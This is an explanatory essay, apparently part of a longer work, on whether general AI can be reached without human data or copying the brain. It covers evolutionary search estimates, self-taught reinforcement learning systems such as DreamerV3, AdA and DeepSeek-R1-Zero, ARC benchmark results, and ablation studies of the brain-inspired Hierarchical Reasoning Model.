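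Engineers also would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so the search would not need to evolve a way for cells to obtain energy. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. The extra food and slower growth that bigger brains required often outweighed their benefits to an animal. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, whereas an engineer could learn from earlier failures and arrange tests of intelligence in order of difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could reduce the computation needed for the search by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

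There are also reasons to think Cotra's figure is too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. One commenter on the forum post calculated that this might not matter much, since an extra 4 × 10^24 operations per second would give every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card. But if each of some 10^21 worm-sized creatures needed a tenth of a card to itself, the total would grow by a factor of 10 million. And if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, engineers might have to simulate many planets before it appeared on one.

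| Assumption | Operations needed | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed surroundings for every small creature | 10^48 | 30.5 |
| Cotra's figure for evolution | 10^41 | 20.5 |
| Engineers save 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 13.3 |
| Engineers save 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 6.2 |
| Engineers save 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | Already possible |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much less computation a search could use than evolution did. Nikolić is right that nobody could rerun evolution today. To conclude that machines must take their learning rules from living things, he would also have to show that the savings are small, and nobody knows whether they are.

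### How learning turns a search into a climb

Savings of many orders of magnitude are more plausible than they sound, because a small change in the feedback can make a hopeless search easy. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this with a simple computer model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated animal has 20 genes, and each gene controls one connection in its brain. Only one combination of connections is useful, and an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none.

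Without learning, evolution has to find one combination among 2^20, or 1,048,576, with nothing to show whether it is getting closer. Even if an animal were born with the right combination, its young probably wouldn't have it, because they would inherit a mixture of its genes and its partner's.

Hinton and Nowlan then allowed some genes to leave their connection open. An animal can set its open connections itself, by guessing, and it gets 1,000 guesses in its lifetime. If it finds the useful combination, it stops and keeps it. Its fitness, which determines how many young it can expect to have, is

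1 + 19 × (guesses left) / 1,000

An animal that never finds the combination has a fitness of 1, and one born with it has a fitness of 20. In the first generation of 1,000 animals, each gene has a 50 percent chance of being open, a 25 percent chance of being right and a 25 percent chance of being wrong. An animal with one or more wrong genes can never succeed. The chance of having none is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent, so only about three of the 1,000 animals can succeed.

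Those three are enough to get evolution started. The formula gives these values for an animal whose other genes are all right:

| Open connections | Chance of finding the combination | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | Born with it | 20 |

Each additional correct gene now makes an animal likely to succeed sooner and have more young, so evolution can favor partial sets of correct genes, where before only the complete set gave any advantage. The right genes spread, and the wrong ones almost disappear within a few dozen generations. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. The young inherit only the genes that made it easy to learn, not what their parents learned.

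The slope is almost level near the top. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an animal with five open connections did nearly as well as one with none, so there was little pressure to make the last few connections inborn, and many genes stayed open. This agrees with Zador's view that inborn skill is worth having when learning is slow, and suggests that there is little selection pressure to make a skill inborn if an animal can learn it quickly.

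Even with learning, the search was large. A thousand animals with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation, which is about as many as there are combinations. Learning helped because a guess takes far less time and energy than producing a new animal, yet Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that it helped evolution almost as much. They also gave the animals the ability to recognise the right combination when they found it. With feedback after every change, an animal could have set its connections one by one in 20 tries. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to provide even the feedback that a complete solution is right.

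### Chaitin's comparison

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin made a more general comparison in his 2012 book *Proving Darwin*. His organisms are computer programs that each calculate one whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. The goal is to reach BB(N), the largest number that any program of N bits can produce. This requires ingenuity, because producing larger numbers takes ever more powerful ways of describing them.

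Chaitin compared three ways of reaching the goal. Exhaustive search tries programs at random, without using the results of earlier attempts. Cumulative evolution makes random changes to the best program so far and keeps a change if it produces a larger number. What he calls intelligent design always makes the best possible change, as an engineer with perfect knowledge would. Ignoring constant factors, he found that they need the following numbers of steps.

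| Method | Steps | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^N | About 1 million | About 10^30 |
| Cumulative evolution | Between N² and N³ | 400 to 8,000 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Intelligent design | N | 20 | 100 |

Random changes slow a search surprisingly little as long as it keeps its improvements. Evolution is slower than a perfect designer, but its speed is much closer to the designer's than to that of exhaustive search. People who compare the number of possible brains with the age of the universe usually overlook the difference between evolution and exhaustive search.

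Chaitin's model does not show that evolving intelligence would take little computation. Some mutated programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no computer program can always tell which ones. Chaitin therefore gives evolution an oracle, an imaginary device that identifies them immediately. His table counts attempted changes but not the work of testing them, which accounts for most of the computation in Shulman and Bostrom's simulation. Each program in his model also gets an exact score, but general intelligence has no comparable score.

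### What automated search has found

For decades, the results on real computers were much less encouraging than these models. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, looked for evolved programs that would have taken an average programmer at least an hour to write, and found none evolved from scratch without human help. One system needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and its code still contained stray characters with errors such as unmatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than 6 million generations.

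Yampolskiy blames the size of the search and the lack of small improvements to guide it. Evolution works well when small changes have small effects, but a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. Most programs are therefore like the animals that can't learn in Hinton and Nowlan's model, for which being almost right is no better than being completely wrong.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), a Google project, made progress by choosing a more suitable task. It evolved learning algorithms and scored them by how well they learned, so a slightly better algorithm usually got a slightly better score. It began with empty programs, changed them at random and kept the best. In one experiment, this process produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error. When the researchers started from an existing algorithm, evolution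 adapted it to the task. For example, it added random noise, similar to a technique called dropout, when a network would otherwise have generalised poorly.

This is direct evidence that a search can find learning rules without a genome to copy or a person to write them. But the algorithms were small, and people had already known the most important one for decades. The researchers also chose the learning tasks and the basic mathematical operations, and they divided every program into parts for setting up the learner, making predictions and learning from the result. The search would have been much harder if it had also had to discover the idea of learning from examples.

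A Google DeepMind team that included David Silver went beyond rediscovery and used a computer to discover a new rule for reinforcement learning (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Nature, 2025). A neural network, the "meta-network", set the updates for many learning agents as they played Atari games. The system then calculated how to change the meta-network so that the agents would earn more reward, and repeated the process. The resulting rule beat every existing one on the Atari games and outperformed several leading human-designed rules on other tasks that were not part of the search.

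Nikolić considered only two alternatives to biology, human design and random search, and this was neither. The result doesn't show, however, that a machine can match the brain's learning rules. The search found a new rule without using records of human play. But people supplied the Atari games and their scores, and they limited the kinds of rule the search could find by designing the meta-network and part of the framework for what the agents should predict, including the value of each action.

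AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind also announced in 2025, uses human knowledge to deal with the problem of broken programs. It asks Gemini language models to suggest changes to a program, tests the new versions automatically, and uses the best ones as the starting point for further suggestions. Because the language models have learned from an enormous amount of code that people wrote, they avoid suggesting most of the useless mutations that would otherwise have to be tested.

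AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 separate multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. DeepMind also reported that an AlphaEvolve program for assigning work to Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

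DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems with parts of the system removed or changed. The results were worse without the evolutionary process, and also when the system used only a small language model, so both the search and the human-trained models contributed. People also had to write the program that scored each attempt. AlphaEvolve can therefore look for a faster algorithm, because a computer can measure speed, but it has no comparable way to look for a better theory of history.

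## What systems learn outside board games without human examples

AlphaEvolve can improve only what a program can score. Go provides such a score because every game ends with a clear winner. It also meets three other conditions that rarely hold together in ordinary life. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out what any move leads to. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and with little computation, which let AlphaZero play millions of games in a day. And a program that plays against itself has an opponent of equal strength, so its games are neither hopeless nor too easy to learn from.

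Someone who opens a restaurant has none of these advantages. She has no rules for predicting how many customers a new menu will attract, and she can't open a million trial restaurants. It may take years to find out whether the business works, and her competitors may be far better than she is. If self-taught systems need all four conditions, AlphaZero's success has little bearing on general intelligence. Researchers have tested whether they do in settings that lack some of the conditions.

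| Setting | Exact rules | Perfect, cheap simulator | Clear result | Opponent of matching strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The video game Minecraft | Yes, but hidden from the learner | Yes, though slower | Only if people choose a goal | No |
| XLand, a simulated 3D world | Yes, some of them hidden | Yes | Yes | Not always, but software can pick tasks of suitable difficulty |
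| Mathematics and programming | Yes | Yes, for running code | Yes, if a computer can check the answer | No, but a model can set itself tasks |
| Opening a restaurant | No | No | Slow and open to dispute | No |

### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players dig up materials in a three-dimensional world and make tools from them. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player must first obtain eleven other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that DreamerV3 is, to their knowledge, the first program to collect diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons.

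DreamerV3 has three neural networks. The world model compresses each image from the game into a short code and learns to predict how the program's actions will affect the next code and any reward. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns entirely from sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates, starting from situations the program has already encountered. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 doesn't search ahead when it chooses an action.

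Each of the ten training runs lasted 100 million steps. That is 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps per second, although the paper gives about 100 days. Each run used one graphics processor for nine days, and every run found at least one diamond. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, started from recordings of paid human players and used 720 processors for nine days.

The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of games at the end of training, or one in 250. The program's average score was 9.1 out of 12, with one point for each item. The best competing method scored 7.1 and never found a diamond.

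DreamerV3 learned without demonstrations, but people gave it a good deal of help with its goals and made the task easier. The 12 items it was rewarded for came from a competition whose organisers knew how to get a diamond, so the rewards marked out the route. The researchers made blocks break faster, because a program that chooses its actions partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps. DreamerV3 could also craft a tool with a single command instead of the usual fiddly process.

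In another experiment, on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the rewards or the images from shaping the world model. Performance depended mainly on learning to predict the images. A learner in a maze with one distant reward can therefore learn how the corridors connect long before it reaches the reward, though it still has to get there once to know where to go.

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. This makes it a fairly general way of learning, but the researchers trained a new network for each task, as DeepMind had done with AlphaZero, so each trained copy is a specialist. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes training DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, on a recorded Minecraft dataset, so Dreamer 4 doesn't add to the evidence for learning from scratch.

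### Learning to handle new tasks in XLand

Training a system on one game does not particularly encourage it to become good at learning others. DeepMind's XLand encourages this by training systems on many different tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the original version, in which each task combines a game, a landscape and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a second version, with more than 10^40 possible tasks and rules that the player may have to discover. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together.

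DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in this world by trial and error. AdA has a first-person view and gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The objects return to their starting positions between trials, but AdA keeps its memory. It gets more reward if it uses the early trials to find out how the task works, so training favours a network that can experiment and remember the results. When researchers later test AdA on a new task, its weights no longer change, so it can store what it learns about the task only in its memory.

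Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach AdA anything, so the training software tests each task first. One method compares AdA's score with the score of a player who does nothing. Another keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. The tasks get harder as AdA improves, which serves much the same purpose as an opponent of matching strength. Agents trained on random tasks did far worse.

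AdA trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of continuous play, on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. For the first part of training, it also learned from a smaller agent that had itself learned from scratch. On 1,000 new tasks, AdA did better with more trials on over 80 percent of them. DeepMind also compared it with human players on 30 tasks that people had designed. AdA improved about as quickly as the humans over the first few trials, although some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

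One of the tasks that people could solve and AdA could not required using one object as a tool to move another. The human players had done this all their lives, but AdA had had little practice because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. XLand's 10^40 tasks are all variations on moving coloured shapes around, so their number is little evidence of how broad AdA's abilities are.

Still, AdA shows that human text isn't essential for learning to adapt quickly to new tasks. Language models acquire from human text the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, whereas AdA learned to adapt within minutes from simulated experience alone. Engineers did have to write XLand, its goals and the software that selects the tasks, so they replaced human data with a carefully built world, much as David Silver proposes to do on a larger scale.

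### Reasoning without human examples of reasoning

The best-known results in mathematics and programming start from language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions chosen for the purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the procedure. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks whether the final result is right. The training then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

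A = (r − average) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more probable and that of the wrong ones less so. (The model also earns a reward for a correct layout, which this example leaves out.)

The method works only if the model sometimes answers correctly. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 15.6 percent chance of success per attempt gets at least one right answer in 16 about 93 percent of the time. If its chance were one in 10,000, it would get a right answer on only about one question in 600.

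DeepSeek's model started at 15.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils. After about 5 million practice answers, it reached 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being told to.

But the model it started from had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, and also answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could then select among them. When DeepSeek tried the method on two smaller models, their AIME scores hardly improved. The method did work on another small model that had specialised in mathematics, which suggests that the content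 of the pretraining matters as well as the model's size.

The training also improved abilities less when a program could not check them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It scored 46.6 percent on a test of following instructions. DeepSeek's final model, R1, which also learned from selected examples and from models of human preferences, scored 83.3 percent. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek had no reliable reward and relied on people to prepare examples.

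People still had to supply R1-Zero's questions and their correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement too. Its model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a short program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that turns a given input into a given output. A computer runs the code to check that the task is valid and the answer is correct.

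The model also earns a reward for setting tasks of the right difficulty. If it solves its own task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − s, except that a task it always or never solves earns nothing. With eight attempts, a task it solves once earns 0.875, one it solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it never solves earns 0. The model thus gives itself challenges matched to its ability, as an equally strong opponent would in a board game.

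One version with 7 billion weights practised only on code but improved by 15.2 percentage points in mathematics. On average across mathematics and coding, the method beat earlier ones that had used tens of thousands of selected examples. Zhao and colleagues speak of "zero data", which is true of this stage of training, but they started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which had learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Larger starting models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. We would expect this if self-set tasks mostly help a model make better use of what it learned in pretraining.

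### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which shares several authors with *Absolute Zero*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that can solve a problem only occasionally will do badly with one attempt and well with several hundred. Two invented problems show how the ranking of models can change with the number of attempts.

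| | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average success with 1 attempt | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had enough attempts. On one set of problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while making some rarer solutions less likely.

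One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning among them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another language model check the reasoning in every answer. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the pretrained models no longer had an advantage on the competition problems tested.

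There is also evidence that longer training can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems. The trained model reliably solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed however many attempts it was given. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun and colleagues chose programming problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They got the learning started by first giving the model partial credit for each test its program passed, and it later solved nearly all problems of that type.

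These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning never adds abilities. They are compatible with what Yue and colleagues observed, because whether it adds them depends on how long training lasts, how varied the problems are and whether the model gets credit for partial success. But all of the models had first learned from human text, so the experiments cannot show what reinforcement learning would achieve alone.

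The distinction between a new ability and greater reliability matters less for long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and a model gets each right 80 percent of the time, it will finish without an error about twice in 10 billion attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. No test with a few hundred attempts could show whether the first model has the ability. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in less than two weeks, which a model that gets one step in five wrong could not have done.

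### Starting without human text

A few researchers have left out pretraining on human data altogether. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Isaac Liao and Albert Gu describe CompressARC, which solves visual puzzles from a collection called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

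CompressARC starts with random weights for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the grids it has been given. If every example extends a red line to the edge, describing that rule once takes less information than listing all the squares, and CompressARC can then use the rule to fill in the missing grid. This is a practical way to approximate the preference for simple explanations. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set with 76,000 weights and about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

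It is an impressive result for a system that has seen nothing before. It also contains a good deal of human design. Liao and Gu built the network so that it treats colours as interchangeable and handles rotated or mirrored grids in the same way, which suits the puzzles people had made. The gap to pretrained systems is large: the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this Anthropic model solved 97.5 percent of a different set of puzzles of the same type. (Small puzzle solvers that take their design from the brain are a separate case.)

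Other researchers keep pretraining but replace some or all of the human data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on strings of matching brackets, produced by simple rules, before training it on English. The pairs of brackets can nest and overlap, so the model has to keep track of which brackets belong together over a distance, as it must with words in a sentence. The model needed a third less training data overall to predict English as well as one trained only on English. This kind of data differs from the synthetic data that companies make with language models, which passes on human knowledge indirectly.

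The model evidently learned something general from the brackets, but it could not learn any English words from them. Artificial data can be more useful for tasks that need less knowledge of that kind. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, makes predictions from tables, such as whether a patient has a disease given a list of measurements. It learned from millions of artificial tables that a program generated from random chains of cause and effect. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat the usual methods, often within seconds.

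TabPFN works because its designers chose artificial tables that resemble real ones in the right ways. They built in a prior about how causes produce data, but no facts about medicine or business. For a wider range of tasks, it is much less clear what the artificial data should look like. No random process will produce the dosage of a drug or contract law, so a system would have to get such knowledge from people or from its own investigations.

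### What ARC-AGI-3 can and cannot test

The ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, is more relevant to the question than a mathematics exam. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on completing levels in few moves compared with people. Humans can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.5 percent when the test appeared in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July.

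On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages the record of what has happened. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and so allows a fair comparison. The higher score comes from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for deciding what Astra should keep in view during a long game.

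The 37-point difference therefore does not reflect progress over time, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). It shows how much a model's ability to learn during a game can depend on the management of its memory, which is where language models have long differed most from people. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI.

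Neither score shows whether general intelligence needs human guidance. Astra had learned from human text before it saw these games, and that text could have taught it that a key probably opens something and that a shrinking bar probably means time is running out. The designers made the games for people, so expectations taken from human writing should often be right. The games also have exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result, which are all of Go's advantages except an opponent of matching strength.

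The test would be more informative with a system that had never seen human data. Such a system would have a fair chance, because the test requires no language or knowledge of facts. AdA was trained without human data, though in a much simpler world, but nobody has reported a test score for it or any similar system. No published system that learned without human data comes near general ability.

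## Has copying the brain helped?

Systems that learned without human data have all stayed narrow, so perhaps they lack something that the brain's design could supply. Many people who call for biological guidance mean copying that design, although Nikolić prefers a different form of guidance. A few good examples are enough to show that the brain is a useful source of ideas, but that claim is easily confused with the claim that engineers must copy some part of the brain to reach general intelligence. An idea from the brain can work well without being necessary, because engineers might have found it some other way or might later replace it.

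Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, argued for the first claim with three colleagues in the 2017 review *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They thought neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and support existing ones, since an algorithm found to resemble something in the brain is a plausible part of a general intelligence. They treated resemblance to the brain as a guide, not a requirement.

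### What AI took from neuroscience

Convolutional networks are the usual example of AI borrowing from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to a line at one angle in one place, and others responded to the same line anywhere within a small region. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of cell, so that later layers could recognise larger patterns even when they had shifted slightly. Yann LeCun's group trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. *Bio-inspired AI* (Dehghani and Levin, 2024) uses these networks as a case study of successful borrowing.

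However, the training method did not come from the cortex. The exact copying of one filter across the whole image did not either, because neurons in different places have no known way of keeping their connections identical. Other designs have also worked in place of this one, in both Go programs and image recognition.

Temporal-difference learning came from the study of animal behaviour. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained conditioning by proposing that an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. The learner corrects its earlier prediction by using

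error = reward + γ × new prediction − old prediction

where γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a program puts its chance of winning a game at 50 percent and, one move later, at 70 percent. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the error is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the program can raise its estimate of the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely resembles this error. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and their activity dropped if the juice did not arrive. Sutton had published the algorithm years earlier, so AI helped to explain the brain. The algorithm might also have been found without studying animals. Arthur Samuel's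 checkers program used a similar method in 1959, and Samuel did not mention animal learning.

Experience replay has a similar history. A program stores its past experiences and trains on a random selection of them, so it doesn't learn only from a run of nearly identical moments. DeepMind's Atari program kept its last million frames for this purpose. Hassabis and his colleagues linked the technique to the hippocampus, a brain region that stores recent experiences and reactivates them during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992 for a practical reason. He considered it wasteful to use each experience only once because trial and error takes a lot of time and effort.

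The transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes much less to neuroscience. Google researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for engineering reasons: it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors, and it connects distant words directly. The word "attention" comes from psychology, but the researchers did not copy the mechanism from a brain circuit. The transformer's success is evidence that a major advance doesn't have to come from copying the brain. Someone who thinks guidance from the brain is necessary can still reply that language models lack exactly the abilities that biology would provide.

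### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers can test whether copying the brain has helped by removing or replacing parts of a brain-inspired system one at a time and measuring the effect. This is called an ablation. It is a more direct test than asking what AI would have lost without neuroscience, because nobody can rerun that history.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), built by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, is a good subject for such a test. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) name three features of the brain that inspired the design: areas arranged in levels, higher levels that work more slowly, and feedback connections that refine an answer. HRM has two small networks, one fast and one slow. The fast network updates its state twice, then the slow one updates once. After two of these cycles, the program reads an answer from the slow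 network. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times. During training, the program corrects its weights after each attempt.

HRM has 27 million weights and no pretraining. It solved 40.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a pretrained reasoning model. HRM solved 5.0 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

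Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the cortex of mice by measuring how many independent patterns each network's activity contains. Activity that varies equally in ten directions scores 10. HRM's slow network scored 89.95 and its fast network 30.22, a ratio of about 3. The corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. The difference between HRM's networks appeared only after training. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the resemblance makes HRM work.

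ARC Prize tested HRM and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize roughly reproduced the public score, getting 41 percent, and then changed parts of the system.

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two networks | Comes within about 5 points of HRM |
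| One round of refinement in the outer loop instead of none | Gains 13 points |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Doubles the score |
| Training only on examples from the 400 tasks in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each training task instead of 1,000 | Comes within 4 points of the best score |

The two-level design therefore contributed little, and even the five-point gap may partly reflect HRM's extra computation. The original paper gave a different impression because it compared HRM with a transformer that scored only 21 percent. According to Wang and colleagues, HRM differed from that transformer by adding both the two-level design and the mechanism that decides how many passes to make. The comparison could not separate their effects.

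This result does not count against every biological idea in HRM. The paper also gave a biological reason for correcting the answer after each pass, based on brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs. But ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already had a similar refinement loop. Engineers therefore did not need the brain to find this kind of loop, even if the brain inspired the one in HRM.

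HRM also learned something narrower than its score suggests. It receives a label for each puzzle and never sees the puzzle's examples alongside the question. It has to learn during training which transformation belongs to each label, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label is new. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) reports about 449 million stored numbers for these labels, more than 16 times as many as HRM has in its networks.

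### A simpler model without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal thought the biological arguments made it hard to understand why HRM worked. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a replacement, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network for both jobs. TRM also keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without biology. One holds the current answer, and the other holds the working that led to it.

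A later model, STRM, simplifies the design further by using a single state (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*).

| | HRM | TRM | STRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 27 million | 5–7 million | 5–7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

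Some of HRM's biologically motivated choices hurt its performance. To save memory, HRM calculates its corrections from only the last step of each network, which Wang and colleagues considered closer to how the brain learns. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put this shortcut into TRM, TRM's Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 56.5 percent. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, reduced the score to 82.4 percent. ARC Prize gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards, but TRM's ARC score needs some caution. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) traces much of that score to a voting step in which the program solves many altered copies of a puzzle and submits the most common answers.

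One idea from HRM has survived these simplifications. In STRM, some parts of the state change completely at every step while others change slowly, and the program reads its answer only from the slower half. When Glass and colleagues made every part change at the same speed, the Sudoku score dropped from 91.2 to 81.9 percent. They think the slow parts help by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles. HRM's designers took the separation of fast and slow processing, among other features, from the brain, although other engineers had built networks with several speeds long before.

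The labels "planner" and "worker" have held up less well. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with HRM's two states while it was solving puzzles. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, but in mazes the fast state carried most of the unfinished path. They also found that recurrent transformers with only one state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that neither shared nor separate networks for the two speeds are consistently better across kinds of puzzle.

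HRM is only one system, and it only loosely resembles a brain. Wang and colleagues say that its two levels are abstractions that do not correspond to particular brain rhythms. The ablations cannot show how well a more faithful copy of the cortex would work. They do show that designers can be wrong about why their system succeeds, so biological explanations should be tested like any other.

### A gain in language

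Sapient has since reported better evidence for its design. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights on 40 billion unique tokens for about $1,500. The model performed about as well as some models with two to seven times as many weights that had trained on at least 100 times as much text.

Most of this efficiency came from three changes other than the brain-inspired design. The company trained the model only on pairs of instructions and answers, scored it only on the answers, and let it read each instruction in both directions. It measured how much these changes helped an ordinary transformer, then switched to the HRM design, using the same amount of computation each time.

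| Test | Ordinary transformer | With the changes to training and reading | With the HRM design as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.6% | 53.2% | 60.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.4% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 35.4% | 48.4% | 56.2% |

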